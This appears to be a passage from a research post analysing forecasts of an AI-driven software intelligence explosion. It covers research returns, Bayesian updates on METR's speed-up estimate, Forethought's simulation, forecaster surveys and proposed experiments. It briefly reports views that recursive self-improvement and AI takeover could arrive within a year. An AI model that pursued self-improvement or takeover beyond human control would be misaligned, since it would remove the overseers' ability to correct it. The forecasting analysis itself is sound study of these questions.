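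The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic is weaker evidence for a high r than it looks, because the shift to large-scale reinforcement learning could have produced it at any value of r. In the earlier example, sustaining such a pace for a year took a 6-fold rise in research effort at r = 2 and a 162-fold rise at r = 0.5. Suppose that added effort had a 30 percent chance of producing the speed-up at r = 2 and a 5 percent chance at r = 0.5. If effort were the only possible cause, the speed-up would raise the odds of r = 2 over r = 0.5 sixfold. If the shift to reinforcement learning also had a 30 percent chance of producing it, the overall probabilities become 51 and 34 percent, and the odds rise by only half.

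| Evidence | Probability if r = 0.5 | Probability if r = 2 | Effect on the odds of r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical estimates between 1 and 2.1 | 14% | 37% | × 2.6 |
| Agent run that improves, then levels off | 90% | 80% | × 0.9 |
| Reported fourfold uplift | 50% | 50% | × 1 |
| Doubled pace at one laboratory | 34% | 51% | × 1.5 |

A forecaster who started at even odds would end at about 3.6 to 1, or a 78 percent probability that r = 2. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given r. Commentary on METR's assessment doesn't count as further evidence, because it draws on the same data.

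A forecast of takeoff also depends on how much gains in efficiency raise research effort. Progress is self-sustaining if a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises effort by more than 0.5 percent when r = 2, or by more than 2 percent when r = 0.5. If the chance that effort responds this strongly is 50 percent at r = 2 and 5 percent at r = 0.5, the evidence on r raises the forecast probability of self-sustaining acceleration from 28 percent to 40 percent. Certainty that r is 2 would raise it only to 50 percent, while certainty that effort responds strongly enough at r = 2 would raise it to 79 percent. On these numbers, better measurements of how much effort AI adds would now be more useful than better measurements of r.

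### Forethought's forecast and the first jump

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) contains the most detailed published forecast of this kind. Its simulation begins when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, and holds compute fixed from then on. It draws its inputs at random from wide ranges. Software progress first becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. After that it speeds up or slows down depending on the research returns r, which range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. Returns then fall to zero as software approaches a limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. Forethought puts the chance of more than three years of progress within one year at about 60 percent, and of more than ten years at about 20 percent.

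Forethought reaches its median r of 1.2 by adjusting the computer vision estimate of 1.4. It first makes the same two kinds of adjustment as in its earlier report, raising the figure to about 4 for new capabilities and post-training, then lowering it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing. It then lowers the figure to 1.7 because some algorithms only became possible as hardware grew, and to 1.2 on the assumption that returns will have worsened by 2030. This r already accounts for fixed hardware, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. Each adjustment is defensible, but most are judgements, and applying the same ones to the language-model value of 1.0 gives about 0.85.

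Uncertainty about r barely changes the chance of three years of AI progress in one year, though it makes more extreme outcomes likelier. Forethought assumes that software has supplied half of recent AI progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. If r were 1, the pace would stay constant after the jump, and any jump of more than sixfold would be enough. Forethought's range for the jump puts the chance of that at 60 percent. Ten years of progress would take a jump of more than 20-fold, which has a 17 percent chance, or about 10 percent after allowing for the limit on software. The full simulation, in which r is uncertain, gives 57 percent for three years and 18 percent for ten.

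The size of the first jump matters more, and the evidence for it is mostly opinion. Five researchers whom Forethought cites guessed that such AI would speed up overall progress by 2 to 20 times. Their average of 5 implies a speed-up of about 10 for software alone. A simple formula that gives labour a weight of one half produces 15, because thirty times as many researchers multiply the pace by 2.8 and thirty times the thinking speed multiplies it by 5.5. With a weight of one third, which is closer to labour's share of spending, these factors fall to about 2 and 3.1. The jump is then about sixfold, almost exactly the amount needed to fit three years of progress into one. The forecast therefore depends on the same unresolved question about experimental compute as the estimates of r.

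Forethought also concedes that weaker AI systems will have found many of the easy improvements before research is fully automated, so the jump might be smaller than the simulation assumes. A variant of the simulation in which AI takes over research gradually still supports Forethought's main conclusion.

### What the disagreements are about

Forethought appears to disagree with Cunningham and colleagues because the two describe laboratories at different stages of automation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much effort AI adds today, while people still do much of the work. Forethought assumes that AI does all of it, so labour rises in proportion to the quality of software. The product of the three factors could be 0.3 now and above 1 after full automation.

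Some evidence suggests that the gap is closing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. They also give reasons for doubt, including public opposition to data centres, which led companies to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. This opposition is a good reason to expect slower growth in compute, but it isn't evidence against an acceleration on existing hardware.

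Ho and Whitfill are more sceptical of the whole method. Their correction for experimental compute puts every estimate of r they consider below 1, but they think an explosion is hard to rule out because the data and the Jones model are both so poor. They describe an alternative model, proposed by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the value of added effort depends on how advanced the software already is. This model avoids the Jones model's prediction of almost instant progress, but it adds a parameter that nobody knows how to estimate. Their criticism is well founded, and it justifies a wide forecast rather than a low one, because a wrong model can err in either direction.

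Srikanth and colleagues, who built AIDE², are more optimistic. They argue that costs rise in ordinary research because the problems get harder while the research process stays equally efficient, and that a system that improves the process itself could offset this. Such improvement is necessary, but a single improvement raises research effort only once, while ideas keep getting harder to find. To keep up, each new agent must improve the process again, by enough to make the next doubling of efficiency cheaper than the last. Passing their ignition test once would not be enough to establish this, and the test's result was inconclusive.

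Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment as showing that no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns would stop further acceleration, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Cotra likewise finds that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it will compound is disputed, and neither a doubled pace nor the lack of an obvious bottleneck settles the question. A laboratory whose staff and compute are both growing can double its pace even when the product of the three factors is well below 1, and returns can diminish gradually.

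Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly because he had already expected something like this result. That is consistent with Bayes' rule. Greenblatt had expected a much smaller speed-up, so he had more reason to change his mind. But the size of an update doesn't show whose earlier forecast was better supported.

### Researchers more capable than any human

Every historical estimate of r is based on human research, but a takeoff would soon involve AI systems much more capable than people. One objection to using these estimates is that they may be nearly irrelevant to such systems. A sufficiently capable researcher might easily find ideas that no number of ordinary researchers could find together. Human researchers have already made the discoveries that were easy for them, but we can infer little from this about how many would be easy for a different kind of mind. A new generation of AI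 might start with a fresh supply of easy discoveries.

Forethought deals with this by converting capability into numbers of researchers. It estimates that training a model with twice the effective compute has about the same effect as doubling the number of copies twice. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. The conversion can work even if no crowd of average researchers could match a genius, as long as each further step in ability speeds up research by about the same factor. For example, if one step multiplies the pace by 1.5, six steps multiply it by about 11.

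We don't know whether the factor stays constant beyond the human range. It might grow, because the world's most capable researcher has no rivals who have already made the discoveries within its reach. It might shrink if experiments, rather than insight, limit the pace of research. Comparing the best human researchers with those just below them would give a hint.

The objection weakens the historical evidence whether it points to a high r or a low one. Suppose there is an even chance that the human record is irrelevant, and that if it is, the historical estimates had a 25 percent chance of coming out as they did for any r of AI researchers. The probabilities in the table above then become 31 percent for r = 2 and about 20 percent for r = 0.5, so the evidence multiplies the odds of r = 2 over r = 0.5 by 1.6 instead of 2.6. Someone who expects an explosion can't use the objection to dismiss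 low estimates of r while still relying on high ones.

### Forecasts before and after the speed-up

In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. They estimated the chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

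The survey also asked how these answers would change after various test results. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would rise to 20.5 and 18 percent. By Bayes' rule, this means the superforecasters considered the result about 2.5 times as likely if the acceleration was coming as if it was not, while the experts considered it hardly informative. Both groups expected to learn little from superhuman scores on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. Because the survey had so few participants, it is useful mainly as a record of opinion before the recent speed-up.

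METR's later estimate for Anthropic, a factor of about 2, makes 8 percent look low. It does not settle the question, because it covers one company over about a year and uses a different baseline.

More recent forecasts have moved later and then earlier. The AI Futures Project, a research group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups from AI before that point. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

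The largest change followed METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

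These forecasts depend heavily on the current speed-up from AI, which METR itself considers very uncertain. They also cover when AI could replace researchers, but not whether progress would then keep accelerating. Good's original argument treated these as one question.

A small change in assumptions can move the forecast date of takeoff a long way. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures model by splitting research judgement into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results hold up at large scale, which AI can practise because the outcome is measurable. The other is recognising whether a measured gain has real value, which is hard to check. If both skills improve quickly, the forecast date for AI that outperforms top experts is June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of the speed, the date is February 2029. No published measurement shows which rate is right,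 and METR's assessment can't distinguish them because it mostly concerns tasks with clear answers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected other reactions to the assessment. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a potential for AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Many others remained sceptical. Those who shortened their forecasts were reacting to the same heavily redacted report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be.

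### Experiments that could settle more

Ho and Whitfill propose randomising researchers' compute budgets, while Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising both labour and compute across teams within a laboratory. Random assignment matters because laboratories normally give more compute to the teams and projects they expect to do best. The experiment would be expensive, but AI labour could replace some of the human labour.

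A cheaper alternative to running trials is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would help show whether labour can replace compute. If the gain from doubling both equals the product of the separate gains, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. If it is larger, doubling one input helps more when the other is doubled too, and σ is below 1. For example, a manager might expect a factor of 1.2 from more researchers, 1.3 from more compute and 1.9 from both. Since 1.9 exceeds the product of the separate gains, 1.56, adding AI researchers without compute would soon stop helping. Managers may be as wrong about this as programmers were about their own speed, so the survey would work best alongside at least a few trials.

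Ho and Whitfill would also test whether algorithms that researchers discover in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones. If most do, a shortage of compute would hold back automated research much less. Measuring algorithmic efficiency at several scales would also improve the estimate of the third factor, because its value of 6.5 assumes that better algorithms and more compute raise capability equally.

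For the second factor, Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of how much extra capability adds to productivity. The trial could assign teams to an older or a newer model, instead of to AI or no AI. Nobody would then have to work without AI, which would avoid much of the trouble that spoiled METR's second trial. The effect would also be large enough to detect. With models four ECI points apart, the threshold corresponds to an 85 percent gain in research effort if r is 1, and a 34 percent gain if r is 2.1. The trial would have to measure the progress of whole teams, because individual speed overstates the gain.

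None of these experiments measures β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. A new experiment could measure it by giving the same agents, with the same budget, several versions of one training program that differ widely in efficiency. With λ = 1, the effort needed for a further 1 percent gain should rise about 3-fold for a tenfold increase in efficiency if r is 2, and 100-fold if r is 0.5. Even noisy data could distinguish these cases. The program would have to be private so that agents could not remember the later improvements, and the result would apply only to agents of that ability working on that kind of program.
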